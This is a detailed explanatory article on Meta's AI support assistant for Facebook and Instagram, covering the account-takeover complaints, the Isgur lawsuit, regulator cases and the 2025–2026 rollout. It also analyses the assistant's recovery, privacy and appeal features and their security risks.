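# The Meta AI Support Assistant on Facebook and Instagram: Capabilities and Rollout

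## How Facebook and Instagram users got help before the assistant

The Meta AI support assistant is a chatbot inside the Facebook and Instagram apps that answers questions about a person's account and makes some requested changes itself. Meta began testing it in December 2025 and released it widely on March 19, 2026.

Before the assistant, most users who needed help relied on help articles, web forms and automated pages, and far fewer could reach a member of staff. How well this worked depended a good deal on the problem. Some users only needed to find a setting, such as the one that makes a profile private. Others appealed after Meta removed a post or account that it decided had broken its rules. Others were locked out because they had forgotten their password, lost their phone or had their account stolen.

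A good help article is enough for a user who cannot find a setting. An appeal takes judgment, because somebody has to compare the content with the rules, but there is seldom much doubt about who owns the account. When an account is lost or stolen, establishing who owns it is the main difficulty. Meta ordinarily identifies people by their login, and the person asking for help cannot log in. Support therefore has to decide who the owner is before it can do anything else, and a thief can fill in the same form and tell the same story as the owner.

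### Proving who owns an account

Account recovery is the process by which a person who cannot log in proves ownership of an account and regains access. The simplest method is a password reset link. The user enters a username, email address or phone number on the login page, and the service sends a link to the email address or phone number already on file. The link contains a code that works once and for a limited time, and whoever opens it can choose a new password. The service does not check that person's identity, so the procedure is secure only if the owner alone can read messages sent to that address or number.

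Because passwords leak and people reuse them, many services offer two-factor authentication (2FA), a login setting that requires a second proof besides the password, usually a short code sent by text message or shown in an app on the owner's phone. A thief who has only the password then can't log in. But if a thief gets into the account and links 2FA to a different phone, the real owner can't log in even after resetting the password, because the codes now appear on that phone.

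*Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a lawsuit over stolen Facebook accounts, draws on press reports to describe how thieves usually take over an account. They get in by guessing the password, stealing cookies (the small files that keep a browser logged in), phishing (tricking the owner into typing the password on a fake page) or posing as Meta's support staff. They then change the password, phone number and email address, and add 2FA or a security key, a small device that serves as the second proof of identity. Automatic recovery messages meant for the owner then go to the thief.

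The remaining evidence is weaker. An identity document helps only if the account has the owner's real name or photographs, and many Instagram accounts have neither. A login from a familiar phone or town suggests that the person is the owner but doesn't prove it. Strict checks can therefore keep rightful owners out, but loosening them to help more owners will, other things being equal, also help more thieves.

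A chatbot that only answers questions can explain where the reset page is, and if the explanation is wrong, the user wastes some time. A chatbot connected to tools can also instruct other software to act on a real account, for example by changing a setting, filing a report or issuing a reset link. A mistake there can lock the owner out or give someone else access. Anyone can start a conversation with the chatbot, so the software needs to check who is asking before it acts.

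### Articles, forms, live chat and paid support

The oldest of the earlier channels is the Help Center, Meta's library of articles and forms on the web and in the apps. The articles explain settings and rules. The forms are for problems that Meta has to act on, such as an impostor's profile or a disabled account. A user fills one in, sometimes attaches a copy of an identity document, and waits. Nobody asks follow-up questions, and a user whose case does not fit the form has no obvious way to explain it.

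For people who could not log in, Meta ran automated recovery pages that looked up the account and sent a code or link to the contact details on file. If that failed, the pages might ask for further proof, which on Instagram could be a short video of the user's face. In December 2022 Instagram collected the steps for hacked accounts on a single page and gave users the option of asking two friends to confirm their identity. Other tools for reporting a hack were inside the app and required users to be logged in. This arrangement is partly at issue in *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, in which the plaintiff, Sara Isgur, alleges that she lost the in-app reporting menus when she lost the account she needed to report.

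In December 2021, Facebook began testing live chat for some English-speaking users who were locked out of their accounts, including creators (people who publish to an audience for a living). Facebook described it as the first live help it had offered to locked-out users. The chat remained a limited trial and was not opened to all users.

In February 2023 Meta began selling access to human support through Meta Verified, a monthly subscription. It started in Australia and New Zealand and reached the United States in March 2023, at $11.99 a month on the web or $14.99 through the phone apps. Subscribers showed a government identity document and received a verification badge, closer monitoring for impostors and access to a person for common account problems. The identity check probably also helped subscribers recover stolen accounts, because Meta already had their document on record. But people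 had to subscribe from an account they could still use, so the plan was little help to anyone who considered it only after being hacked.

Revenue per user helps explain why everyone else had so little access to staff. Isgur's lawyers cite roughly three billion monthly Facebook users and average worldwide revenue of $40.60 per user in 2023. A Meta Verified subscriber on the web paid about $144 a year. A careful review of one ownership dispute could easily cost much of what Meta earned from an ordinary user in a year. Meta kept its free help mostly automated and did not gather its help tools into one in-app support hub until December 2025.

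### The attorneys general's letter of March 2024

By then many users had complained to the government. On March 5, 2024, the attorneys general of 40 states and the District of Columbia wrote to Meta's chief legal officer about stolen and inaccessible accounts. Their letter, the National Association of Attorneys General's *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), gives the best available figures on the scale of the problem. New York's office received 73 complaints about account takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019. By the end of 2023 the number had reached 783, and another 128 arrived in January 2024. Between 2022 and 2023, complaints rose by 740% in Vermont, 330% in North Carolina, 270% in Pennsylvania and 256% in Illinois.

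Even the smallest of the four increases, 256%, means that complaints were about three and a half times as numerous as the year before. However, the figures count complaints to state offices rather than account thefts, and some of the growth may reflect people learning that an attorney general would take up their case. The attorneys general also gave no totals behind the percentages, and in a state as small as Vermont a few dozen complaints could produce a large percentage increase. They acknowledged that takeovers affect all social media but put Meta's platforms "in a league of [their] own", without giving figures for any other company. New York's raw counts are the strongest evidence, and they adequately support the main point.

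The users' own accounts, which the attorneys general quoted, explain more about why support failed. One person could not recover an account because a hacker had replaced its email address and phone number, and Facebook had meanwhile disabled it over what the hacker posted. Another user lost several business pages in April 2023 to a hacker who ran improper advertisements. The user's business bank account was charged $500, later refunded, and Facebook suspended the user's account. The user sent in an identity document and the required form but heard nothing. A third user had spent two years filing appeals over a 15-year-old account that Facebook disabled in April 2022. In another case, friends reported a stolen profile as fake, and Facebook replied that it did not break the rules.

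Several of these people had more than one problem at once. A hacker takes over the account and posts something forbidden, and Meta's enforcement system disables the account. The owner then has to prove ownership and also win an appeal over content someone else posted. Separate forms for hacked and disabled accounts work poorly in that situation.

The attorneys general asked Meta to spend substantially more on preventing account takeovers and responding to victims, and said they refused "to operate as the customer service representatives of your company". They also asked for the number of takeovers in the previous five years, the suspected causes, and details of Meta's safeguards, procedures and staffing. They noted that complaints rose around the time Meta announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, which reportedly affected security, privacy and integrity staff, but said they could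 not be certain the two were connected.

### Isgur v. Meta

Isgur and her lawyers filed their lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18, 2024, on behalf of everyone who had lost a personal Facebook account and not recovered it after March 2023. They allege that after the first round of layoffs, Meta dismissed another 10,000 people in early 2023, concentrated in customer service and support, and left users with automated systems that did not work. They say this predictably led to the rise in complaints.

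The timing fits that explanation but does not establish it. New York's figures cover only 2019 and 2023, so they cannot show whether the rise coincided with the layoffs, and takeovers may have increased for other reasons, including more active thieves. The complaint is also imprecise. It alleges in some places that Meta "decimated" its support team and in others that Meta eliminated the team altogether. It also states that takeover complaints rose "from 270% to 740%" in a year, as though a single rate had climbed, but the attorneys general had reported separate increases in separate states, the lowest of them 256%.

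Isgur's own story is also an allegation, but it is more useful because it follows one person through nearly every channel. On the evening of June 21, 2023, someone took over her Facebook and Instagram accounts and immediately changed the password, phone number and email address. Facebook notified her of the change, but she could no longer log in. That evening she went through the automated steps available to someone without an account and uploaded a copy of her driver's license, without success. The next day she reported the theft from her partner's account. She then left a message at a headquarters number she found online and wrote a letter to Meta's offices in Menlo Park. She says none of this brought a reply.

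About a week after the theft, a friend called Isgur. The thief, writing as Isgur, had obtained the friend's email address, phone number and list of contacts, and the friend had become suspicious only when asked for a Social Security number. Other friends reported the account to Facebook, but at least two more scam posts followed. In late October, Isgur learned that a cousin had died earlier that month. The family had shared the news only on Facebook, and she had missed the memorial service. In November, she complained to California's attorney general and the FBI. She still had not recovered the account when she sued.

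The legal claim is based on Meta's terms of service, in which the company promises to work hard to maintain the security of its products, including their availability. Isgur argues that leaving owners shut out of stolen accounts breaks that promise. The terms also cap Meta's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the past year, so she asks for $100 per class member. She also asks for a court order restoring access.

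Judge William Orrick dismissed all the claims on January 26, 2026, but let the plaintiffs try again. They had not identified which promises in the terms Meta had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). Orrick disagreed with Meta that the terms ruled out the lawsuit altogether, MLex reported in *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026). He also thought the plaintiffs could probably pursue another argument, about the license that users give Meta over their content. That argument appears to be that people who cannot reach their accounts cannot delete their content, and so cannot withdraw the license.

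The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint, and in April 2026 Meta asked the judge to dismiss that one too. Meta argued that its terms do not guarantee access to an account or an unconditional right to delete data or revoke the license, according to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026).

In the latest reported step, in July 2026, the judge indicated that the claims would probably go ahead, as Yuan wrote in *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward* (2026). By then the plaintiffs were making a more serious accusation, that Meta deliberately keeps people out of their hacked accounts so that it can keep profiting from their data, as Attridge reported in *Judge likely to advance class action over hacked Facebook accounts* (2026). At this stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they would amount to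 a legal wrong. Letting the claims proceed would therefore not confirm the allegations about the layoffs or Meta's motives.

### Hacked accounts before the Irish regulator

Users in the European Union could also complain to a privacy regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on complaints against Meta from across the EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, although EU law gives them no right to customer support. Someone who cannot log in usually cannot download that copy, which gives the regulator a reason to step in.

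One such complaint reached the commission on January 7, 2024, from a user who had lost an Instagram account to a hacker. Two-factor authentication, set up after the hack, kept the owner out. The user had asked Meta for access and a copy of the data but received neither. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2024), the commission judged that the two sides could probably settle and put the matter to Meta. Meta passed it to what it called a specialist team, which found signs of compromise on the account and agreed to help the owner back in.

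The user then wrote again to report difficulties getting back to the account and the data. The commission contacted Meta again, and on June 11, 2024 Meta confirmed that the user had full access and a complete copy. The user told the commission on July 5 that this was satisfactory. The case took 156 days from complaint to confirmed access, with a regulator pressing on the user's behalf.

In another *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2024), dated October 14, the commission described a similar case. In December 2023 a user complained that Instagram had suspended or deleted an account after an alleged hack. Meta again referred the matter to its specialist team, which found signs of compromise and restored access. The user did not write back, and the commission treated the complaint as settled.

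The two published settlements suggest that these users struggled more with getting their cases to the right staff than with any inability at Meta to tell owner from thief. Meta had specialists who could examine a hacked account, recognize the theft and return the account to its owner. Both users had contacted Meta before they complained, but the record shows a specialist review only after the regulator asked. Two settlements are too few to generalize from, and the commission doesn't say how many similar complaints ended worse.

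Human review did not settle every dispute. In August 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) decided the case of a Facebook user whose account Meta had disabled for what it called an egregious breach of its rules. The case did not involve a hack. The user denied any breach and objected that Meta had given no reasons. In August 2019, six years before the decision, the user had asked for the saved messages and phone numbers in the account. Meta said that its review team had examined the flagged content and that the user had lost an appeal after a manual review. It still refused to give the precise reasons, arguing that disclosure could harm people who had reported the behavior or suffered from it.

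### Misuse of Meta's internal recovery tool

Users who knew someone at Meta could also get help unofficially. Employees could use an internal channel called "Oops", short for Online Operations, to help acquaintances who had forgotten their login details or lost an account to a hacker. In November 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over the previous year for improperly taking over users' accounts. Some were contract security guards at Meta's offices who had access to Oops, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *WSJ report* (2022).

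Oops was meant for limited circumstances, but it handled about 50,270 tasks in 2020, up from 22,000 three years earlier, according to figures repeated in TheWrap's *Meta Fired More Than 2 Dozen Workers for Taking Over Customer Accounts*. Some workers allegedly took thousands of dollars in bribes from outside hackers for access to accounts. Meta had recently told its employees to stop using the system, according to Fox Business' summary of the Journal's findings in *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'*.

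All of this coverage goes back to one Journal article, which relied on internal documents and people familiar with the matter, so the number of outlets repeating it doesn't make it more reliable. However, the allegations are specific and fit the rest of the evidence. Ordinary users struggled to reach anyone who could restore an account, which made an insider's help worth paying for. The guards and other insiders could start a reset for an acquaintance, and a hacker could pose as that acquaintance or bribe the insider. Human and automated recovery therefore had the same weakness when the person or program able to reset an account did not reliably establish who owned it.

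## December 2025: the support hub and the first test

On December 4, 2025, Meta published a blog post, *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, announcing a support hub, a test of an AI assistant and several changes to account recovery. Meta conceded in the post that its "support hasn't always met expectations", but it did not say what had gone wrong or mention the attorneys general's letter or the lawsuit over stolen accounts.

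### What Meta launched and what it tested

The support hub in the Facebook and Instagram apps lets users report account problems, look for answers and find Meta's other help tools. Meta began releasing it worldwide that day on iPhones and Android phones. The hub's search function, powered by Meta's general-purpose assistant, Meta AI, was meant to answer account questions quickly.

The support assistant was at a much earlier stage. Meta wrote that it was testing the assistant "first on Facebook globally". A spokesperson said that it was in the "early stages of testing" and that only some Facebook users around the world could try it, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system*. Those users opened it from the hub. Instagram users got the hub and the search but not the assistant. Meta said it was exploring whether to bring the assistant to its other apps, but didn't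 name one or give a date. When it released the assistant more widely in March, Meta (2026) said it had "previewed" the tool in December.

The test version was meant to give people instant, personalized help with recovering an account, updating settings or managing a profile. Recovery is the riskiest of these tasks. Meta did not say in December whether the assistant would make changes itself or only tell users how to make them, or what it would check before helping someone recover an account. Engadget also found it unclear whether users could get from the assistant to a human employee.

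Engadget raised with Meta the problem that people who can't log in may not be able to reach recovery help inside the app. The spokesperson referred these users to Meta's recovery page on the web. Some could presumably open the hub on another device or from a relative's account, as Sara Isgur did when she reported her stolen account from her partner's. For those who couldn't, the changes to the recovery process mattered more than the assistant.

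### Changes to account recovery

Meta said it had used AI to update account recovery on Facebook and Instagram, and that users would now see suitable options at the right time. It described four changes.

The process can start before anyone asks for help, with a text message or email about risky activity on the account. Meta said it had improved these alerts. An alert warns the owner, who may be the only person who knows that the attempt is not genuine, but it doesn't verify who is trying to get in. It only helps if it reaches an address or phone that the thief doesn't control and the owner reads it in time.

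The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US government systems, requires a notice after every account recovery. The service must send it to every email address and phone number it holds for notifications, with instructions for anyone who did not request the recovery. It must also let users register at least two of these addresses or numbers, so that a thief who has broken into one mailbox can't easily hide the recovery from the owner. These rules do not bind Meta, but they show what a useful alert requires.

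When someone tries to log in or recover an account, Meta checks the device and location. It said its systems now recognized people's usual devices and familiar places "better than ever", but gave no error rate. A match links the request to a known device but doesn't identify the person using it, so a thief with a stolen phone or a hostile partner using the home computer could pass. An owner who has lost a phone while traveling could fail. A thief who controls an account for months might also get a new device recognized, unless the service ignores logins made after the theft.

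Meta then adapts the remaining steps to the case. It promised "clearer guidance and simpler verification" but did not publish how it decides who gets the simpler version. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes how such systems generally work. When a person enters a username, the service compares technical details, such as the browser and network address, with those of earlier logins and calculates a risk score. If the risk is low, recovery goes ahead as usual, for example with a code sent to the email address on file. At medium risk the service adds a challenge, such as a question about the account, and at high risk it may block the attempt.

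The researchers tested this on Google accounts they had created, changing the browser and network address between attempts. If the owner's phone was still signed in, Google sent it a prompt with a button marked "Yes, it's me". When the request came from an unfamiliar browser and network, Google also displayed a two-digit number on the recovery page, and the user had to pick that number from three shown on the phone.

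The difference was larger for accounts with two-factor authentication by text message. Someone who had lost access to the account's email could still use a familiar browser to confirm the phone number and register a new email address. Google then notified the owner, who could stop the reset, and sent a reset message to the new address after 48 hours. From an unfamiliar browser, the same person could not recover the account. Büttner and colleagues also found risk-based recovery at LinkedIn and Amazon, but not at Dropbox or the game store GOG. They did not test Meta, which announced no comparable waiting period in December.

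The adaptive steps therefore set how much proof the service asks for, but they don't prove anything about the person. They spare many owners unnecessary work. However, if the service wrongly judges a thief to be low-risk, the thief gets the easier route.

#### The selfie video

Of the four changes, only the optional selfie video checks the person's physical features. Meta had announced a test of the method in October 2024 and its extension to the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea in March 2025 (*Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access*, 2024). Some users had sent in selfie videos before the test, but manual checks took time, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. Facial recognition automated the comparison.

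The user records a short video while turning their head in different directions. Software converts the face into an embedding, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with embeddings of faces in photos on the user's Facebook or Instagram profile, including old Facebook profile pictures. A successful match usually takes about a minute, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*. If the software finds no match, or the user declines facial recognition, a human may review the video, or Meta may ask for another kind of proof. Meta says it asks for consent each time and deletes the embeddings after the comparison.

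Meta treats a match as confirmation of identity and lets the person back in, according to its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*. A match shows only that the face in the video resembles a face in the account's photos. This is good evidence of ownership if the account is full of pictures of its owner, but much weaker evidence if most of them show friends or family. If the photos show only a dog or a company logo, there is no face to compare. A thief who controls the account could also upload photos of themselves, and Meta does not say whether it excludes photos added after a suspected theft.

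Meta argued in 2024 that selfie videos would be harder for hackers to abuse than identity documents. This is plausible, since a thief can submit a stolen or forged document without appearing on camera. But a thief could also use profile photos, which are often public, to make a fake video. In *Upload a video selfie to get your Facebook or Instagram account back*, a writer for the security company Malwarebytes welcomed Meta's use of facial recognition against scam ads but was "far less fond of" using it for account recovery.

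The NIST standard is stricter on this point. If a service has never verified the account holder's identity, recovery requires a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to a confirmed address, or the help of a contact chosen in advance. Resembling the profile pictures would not be enough. People can't use any of these methods if they never saved a code or chose a contact and a thief has replaced their email address and phone number. The selfie video lets them recover their accounts, with a somewhat higher risk of letting in the wrong person.

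### The two 30% figures

In its announcement, Meta said that new account hacks on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in the past year, and that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. It published no underlying numbers for either figure.

The fall in hacks would be a considerable achievement if the count is sound, but Meta did not explain how it identifies a hack. The count may miss thefts that nobody reports and no system detects. Meta also did not say how common hacks were before the fall. If they had first grown by 256%, as complaints to the Illinois attorney general did in a year, and then fallen by 30%, they would still be about two and a half times as common as before the rise.

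Two sets of figures from outside Meta are compatible with a decline in account hacking on Facebook and Instagram, but do not support one. In the United Kingdom, reports of hacked social media and email accounts rose 57%, from 22,530 in 2023 to 35,434 in 2024, according to Durham Police's *Action Fraud issue new warning about social media and email account hacking* (2025). Most of that rise probably came before the period Meta was describing. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025) gives figures closer to that period, from a US survey of the general public. Among identity crime victims in the survey, the share reporting a social media takeover rose from 29.4% in 2024 to 35.3% in 2025. That share covers all platforms, though, and it can rise even if the number of victims falls.

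Meta credited the decline to "smarter AI and stronger security tools" without saying how much each contributed. That year it also introduced passkeys on Facebook and Messenger, which let people sign in with a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN. Someone signing in with a passkey has no password to type into a fake page, so some of the decline may have had little to do with AI.

The recovery figure is harder to interpret. The success rate is presumably the share of recovery attempts that succeed, and "relative" most likely means that Meta divided the new rate by the old one. If so, a rise from 20% to 26% and a rise from 50% to 65% would both be 30% increases, although they would mean very different things for users.

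| Success rate before | After a 30% rise | Still locked out, per 100 attempts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 95 | 93.5 |
| 20% | 26% | 80 | 74 |
| 50% | 65% | 50 | 35 |
| 70% | 91% | 30 | 9 |

If Meta's success rate started at 20%, about three-quarters of attempts would still fail, compared with fewer than one in ten if it started at 70%. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a rise of more than 30% is possible only from a starting rate below about 77%. This means that at least 23 of every 100 attempts to recover a hacked account in the US and Canada failed before the improvement, and the true number may have been much higher.

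The success rate also depends on which attempts Meta counted. Leaving out people who gave up halfway would raise it. A thief who got into an account by posing as its owner might also count as a success, unless Meta checked afterward who had regained access. Meta did not report how often the wrong person recovered an account, a figure needed to judge whether simpler verification had also made theft easier.

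Both figures describe the period before the announcement, so neither measures the support assistant. The assistant was still in early testing with some Facebook users when Meta published them.

### How the press received the announcement

Several outlets missed that distinction. iPhone in Canada's *Meta Launches Unified Support Hub for Facebook, Instagram* (2025) credited the fall in hacks to the "new support system", which Meta had only begun releasing that day. Çıtak's *Meta claims AI reduced hacks by 30% as it revamps support tools* (2025) at least attributed the claim to Meta in its headline.

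*Meta Turns to AI for Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (eWeek, 2025) was the most favorable article about the overhaul and the least accurate. It included WhatsApp, though Meta had announced changes only for Facebook and Instagram. It also presented the selfie video as a feature of the assistant, when Meta had listed it among the changes to the ordinary recovery process. Both eWeek and iPhone in Canada wrote as though Meta had decided to expand the assistant to other apps.

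Other writers judged the announcement by Meta's past support. Engadget called the company's automated processes "broken" and said some users had found small claims court a more reliable way to get help. It said a Meta Verified subscription was the best way to reach live support, but that many subscribers reported the chat could not resolve complex problems. PhoneArena's *Meta tries to fix its biggest headache* responded to Meta's admission with "what an understatement!" Its writer remained skeptical, having seen the company do nothing about a hijacked Instagram account some months earlier.

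The coverage contained little evidence about how well the assistant worked. None of eWeek, Engadget or PhoneArena reported trying the test version or speaking to anyone who had, though eWeek headed one section "An assistant that's actually working".

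## March 2026: the release and what the assistant could do

Meta released the assistant widely on March 19, 2026, about three and a half months after announcing the Facebook test. It became available in the Facebook and Instagram apps for iPhone and Android, and in both services' Help Centers on desktop. Instagram and desktop access were new, since people in the test had opened the assistant from the support hub in the Facebook app.

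Meta announced the release in a post that also set out plans to use more AI for content enforcement, which means finding and removing posts, ads and accounts that break its rules. Some coverage gave more prominence to those plans, including RTÉ's report, *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*. The assistant responds to users who ask for help, while enforcement systems examine content whether or not anyone has asked. When a user reports a post or appeals a removal, the request starts with the assistant and the decision comes from enforcement.

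### Countries and languages

Meta first described the release as global, as did launch-day reports such as iPhone in Canada's *Facebook, Instagram Get Faster AI Support* (2026). At 1:30 p.m. Pacific time the next day, Meta corrected the announcement to say that the assistant was going to countries and territories where the general Meta AI assistant was already available. Meta left "globally" in the summary at the top of the main post, and its product page also describes the assistant as available globally to anyone who is logged in.

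Meta did not name the places it had left out. Six days before the release, it listed Meta AI as available in more than 200 countries and territories across Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. The same page gives a figure of 186 countries for the separate Meta AI mobile app, which people don't need to use the support assistant.

The larger figure implies that the correction excluded fewer than 50 places, if Meta counts them the way the standard international list of country codes does. That list has 249 entries, including Antarctica and several uninhabited islands, so even fewer of the excluded places would have any users. Some of the rest may be countries that block Facebook and Instagram, such as China and Russia, where the correction would make little practical difference.

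The correction did not exclude all of Europe. Meta AI began rolling out in March 2025 to 41 European countries, including those in the European Union, and 21 overseas territories, according to Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025).

Meta promised the assistant in every language that Facebook and Instagram support "for support topics", but did not publish a list. That could mean every language in the apps' menus, or only those in which Meta offers help articles. Either list is probably longer than that of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which officially supported text chats in 13 languages shortly before the release (counting Hindi twice, because Meta lists its romanized form separately). Polish was not one of them, but if Meta kept its promise, a user in Warsaw could get account help in Polish from the support assistant.

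### Opening the assistant

Facebook users can select the assistant in Help & Settings. Instagram users can find it under Settings and activity, then More info and support. Meta also lists the support hub in either app and the Help Centers on the web as ways to reach the assistant. When Meta introduced the hub, Social Media Today noted that its prompts for common account questions lead to AI support, so some users will reach the assistant without looking for it.

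The user then describes the problem in ordinary words. According to Meta, the assistant gives information, guides the user through the steps, or makes the change itself if the user wants.

Only a user can start a chat with the assistant. Meta gives this as a safety tip and warns people to be suspicious of emails or messages that pretend to come from the company. If the assistant contacted people first, thieves could more easily pose as Meta's support staff. But the rule protects only people who know it, and it doesn't help someone who searches the web for help and lands on a fake support page.

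### The five kinds of action

Meta said the assistant could answer any question, such as one about notification settings or a new feature, and could act on "a growing set of requests", of which it listed five.

Meta has not published how the assistant turns a request into a change. In similar chatbots, a language model usually converts the user's message into a structured command, such as one that sets the audience for future posts to friends. Separate software checks whether the account is allowed to issue that command. If so, it runs the command and returns a result, which the model describes to the user. The model can choose the wrong command or report that a failed change succeeded. The permission check should be in the separate software because users can sometimes write messages that cause a language model to violate its instructions.

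#### Reporting scams, impostors and harmful content

A user who finds a fake profile can ask the assistant to report it. An illustration on Meta's product page shows a report form inside the chat, which suggests that the user fills in the report, or at least approves it, before it is sent. The assistant can also show users what happened to their reports.

Enforcement systems and human reviewers, not the assistant, decide whether a reported profile breaks the rules. Meta plans to give more of this work to AI over the next few years and use fewer outside contractors. Friends had managed to report the stolen profile in the attorneys general's letter, so an easier report form would not have changed Facebook's decision about it.

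#### Explaining removals and tracking appeals

A user can ask why Meta took down a post, what the appeal options are and where an existing appeal stands. Meta lists this among the assistant's actions, although most of it is looking up information. The March announcement does not make clear whether the assistant could also file an appeal. The product page mentions learning about appeal options and tracking an appeal's status, but one of its illustrations also shows an option to request a review. By December 2026, Meta's *Account recovery & support* listed "submitting appeals" among the things the assistant does.

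Meta decides the outcome of any appeal a user chooses to file. It said people would continue to play "a key role" in its most critical decisions and gave appeals of disabled accounts as an example. It made no such commitment about appeals over a single post. In December it had said that AI assisted with appeals in "eligible cases", without saying which cases were eligible.

#### Privacy settings

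The assistant can change privacy settings itself, without a reviewer. The user says who should be able to see something, and the assistant explains the relevant setting or changes it. The product page lists notification preferences in the same group. The main risk is that the assistant changes the wrong setting.

#### Passwords

Meta says the assistant can reset a password "securely". The product page illustrates this with a box of password options but doesn't explain what makes the reset secure. Services commonly ask for the current password before accepting a new one, so someone who picks up an unlocked phone can't lock the owner out. The assistant would remove that protection if it treated being logged in as sufficient proof of identity, but would largely preserve it if it sent a reset link to the address on file.

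Meta also does not say where the user types the new password. A separate form would be much safer than the chat, where the password could end up in the stored conversation.

#### Profile settings

Meta's announcement gave no examples of profile settings. The product page says the assistant can change contact information and set up two-factor authentication, though it lists both under other headings. These settings determine who can recover the account, and a thief usually changes them.

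In the same post, Meta described an enforcement system that had stopped a theft by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta said each change alone looked harmless to a human reviewer, but the AI flagged the combination as a threat. The assistant could help a user make the last two changes in a single conversation. Meta did not say whether the enforcement system also monitors changes made through the assistant, or whether the assistant asks for further proof before it replaces an email address.

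### What worked on Facebook and on Instagram

The assistant answered questions in both apps, but at release it could take the listed actions only on Facebook. Meta promised those actions for Instagram "in the future" in its announcement and "soon" on the product page. Meta was still using "soon" on November 23, 2026.

| Request | Facebook, March 2026 | Instagram, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a feature or setting | Answer | Answer |
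| Report a scam, impostor or harmful content | Answer, and help filing and tracking the report | Answer; action promised |
| Ask about removed content or an appeal | Reason for the removal, appeal options and status | Answer; action promised |
| Change a privacy setting | Answer or change | Answer; action promised |
| Reset a password while logged in | Answer or reset | Answer; action promised |
| Change a profile setting | Answer or change | Answer; action promised |
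| Get help logging in | Select cases in the US and Canada | Select cases in the US and Canada |

On Instagram, the assistant could explain how to make an account private, but the user still had to open the menu and change the setting. This helped people who couldn't find the setting, but a general explanation of the rules was less useful to someone who wanted to know why Meta had removed a particular photo. Meta advertised "personalized assistance" without distinguishing between Facebook and Instagram, so the Instagram version may have been able to look at some account details, though it couldn't yet make changes.

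Many people link their Facebook and Instagram accounts in Accounts Center, a page where Meta keeps password and contact settings for both. Meta did not say whether the Facebook assistant could access a linked Instagram account through Accounts Center.

### Example: changing a privacy setting

For example, a logged-in Facebook user in Canada who wants only friends to see their posts can open Help & Settings, select the assistant and type the request. Meta documents each of these steps, and its product page shows the assistant sending a message about updating the visibility of Facebook posts.

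A request to limit who can see a user's posts could refer to either of two Facebook controls. One sets the audience for future posts and is easy to reverse. The other limits all past posts at once, and undoing it requires the user to change the audience of each old post individually. A careful employee would ask which one the user meant. Meta has not documented whether the assistant asks, or whether it would choose the milder change when a request is unclear.

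Meta says the assistant acts "if you'd like", so users evidently have some choice between getting instructions and having the assistant make the change. Meta has not documented whether the assistant shows the old and new settings side by side, or whether the user must press a button to confirm. These details matter most when the assistant could mistake a question for a request, as with "Can I hide my posts from people I don't know?"

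After the change, it is worth checking the result in the ordinary privacy menu, because the assistant bases its message on what the software returned and could be wrong. Meta does not say whether users can undo the change in the chat.

### Example: asking why Meta removed a post

A second Facebook user finds that a post has disappeared. The table below shows what Meta has and has not documented about this request.

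| Step | Documented | Not documented |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks what happened to the post | Where to find the assistant; the user can write in ordinary words | How it identifies the post if Meta has removed several |
| The assistant explains the removal | An illustration shows an explanation of removed content | How detailed the reason is and where the text comes from |
| The user asks for a review | The same illustration shows an option to request one | Whether the user can add context or evidence |
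| Meta reviews the post | AI assists in some appeals | Whether a person looks at this one |
| The user follows the appeal | The assistant can track its status | How long the decision takes |

The most important unknown is where the assistant's explanation comes from. Meta's enforcement systems presumably record which rule a post broke. If the assistant repeats that record, the user learns the official reason, whether or not the decision was right. If the language model instead writes its own explanation from the post, it can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the removal, and the user might then dispute the wrong reason in an appeal.

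Meta may not be willing to share much of even an accurate record. It refused to give precise reasons in the disabled-account case that Ireland's Data Protection Commission decided in August 2025. An assistant working under the same policy could name the broad rule but omit the fact the user needs for an appeal. The illustration shows that Meta intended to give some explanation, but not how useful that explanation would be in a disputed case.

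In March 2026, the same user could have asked the assistant on Instagram how removals and appeals work. Meta had not yet promised a date for its other features there.

### Login help

Meta released login help separately. On March 19 it said it had begun offering the assistant to people who needed help logging into Facebook or Instagram, "starting with select cases in the US and Canada". It planned to add more countries and more types of access problem soon.

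This service covered Instagram from the start, so the assistant was helping some people get into Instagram accounts before it could change a privacy setting for a logged-in Instagram user. Locked-out users had the most to gain, but the order is surprising from a security point of view, because a mistaken privacy change can usually be reversed, while a mistake in login help can give the account to a thief.

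Meta did not define the "select cases". It may have started with easy ones, such as people who had forgotten a password but were using a familiar phone, or with people who could not regain access through the ordinary recovery pages. Automatic help would be fairly safe for the first group, but the second would include thieves who had failed the normal checks as well as many rightful owners who had lost their email address or phone.

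Meta also did not say what the assistant could do for these people. It might only have pointed them to the right recovery page, or it might have sent a code or password reset link itself. The product page lists "Help you regain access to your account" among the assistant's functions, which could mean either. If the assistant could send a link, it was taking an action on Instagram accounts, even though Meta's general list of actions did not yet apply to Instagram.

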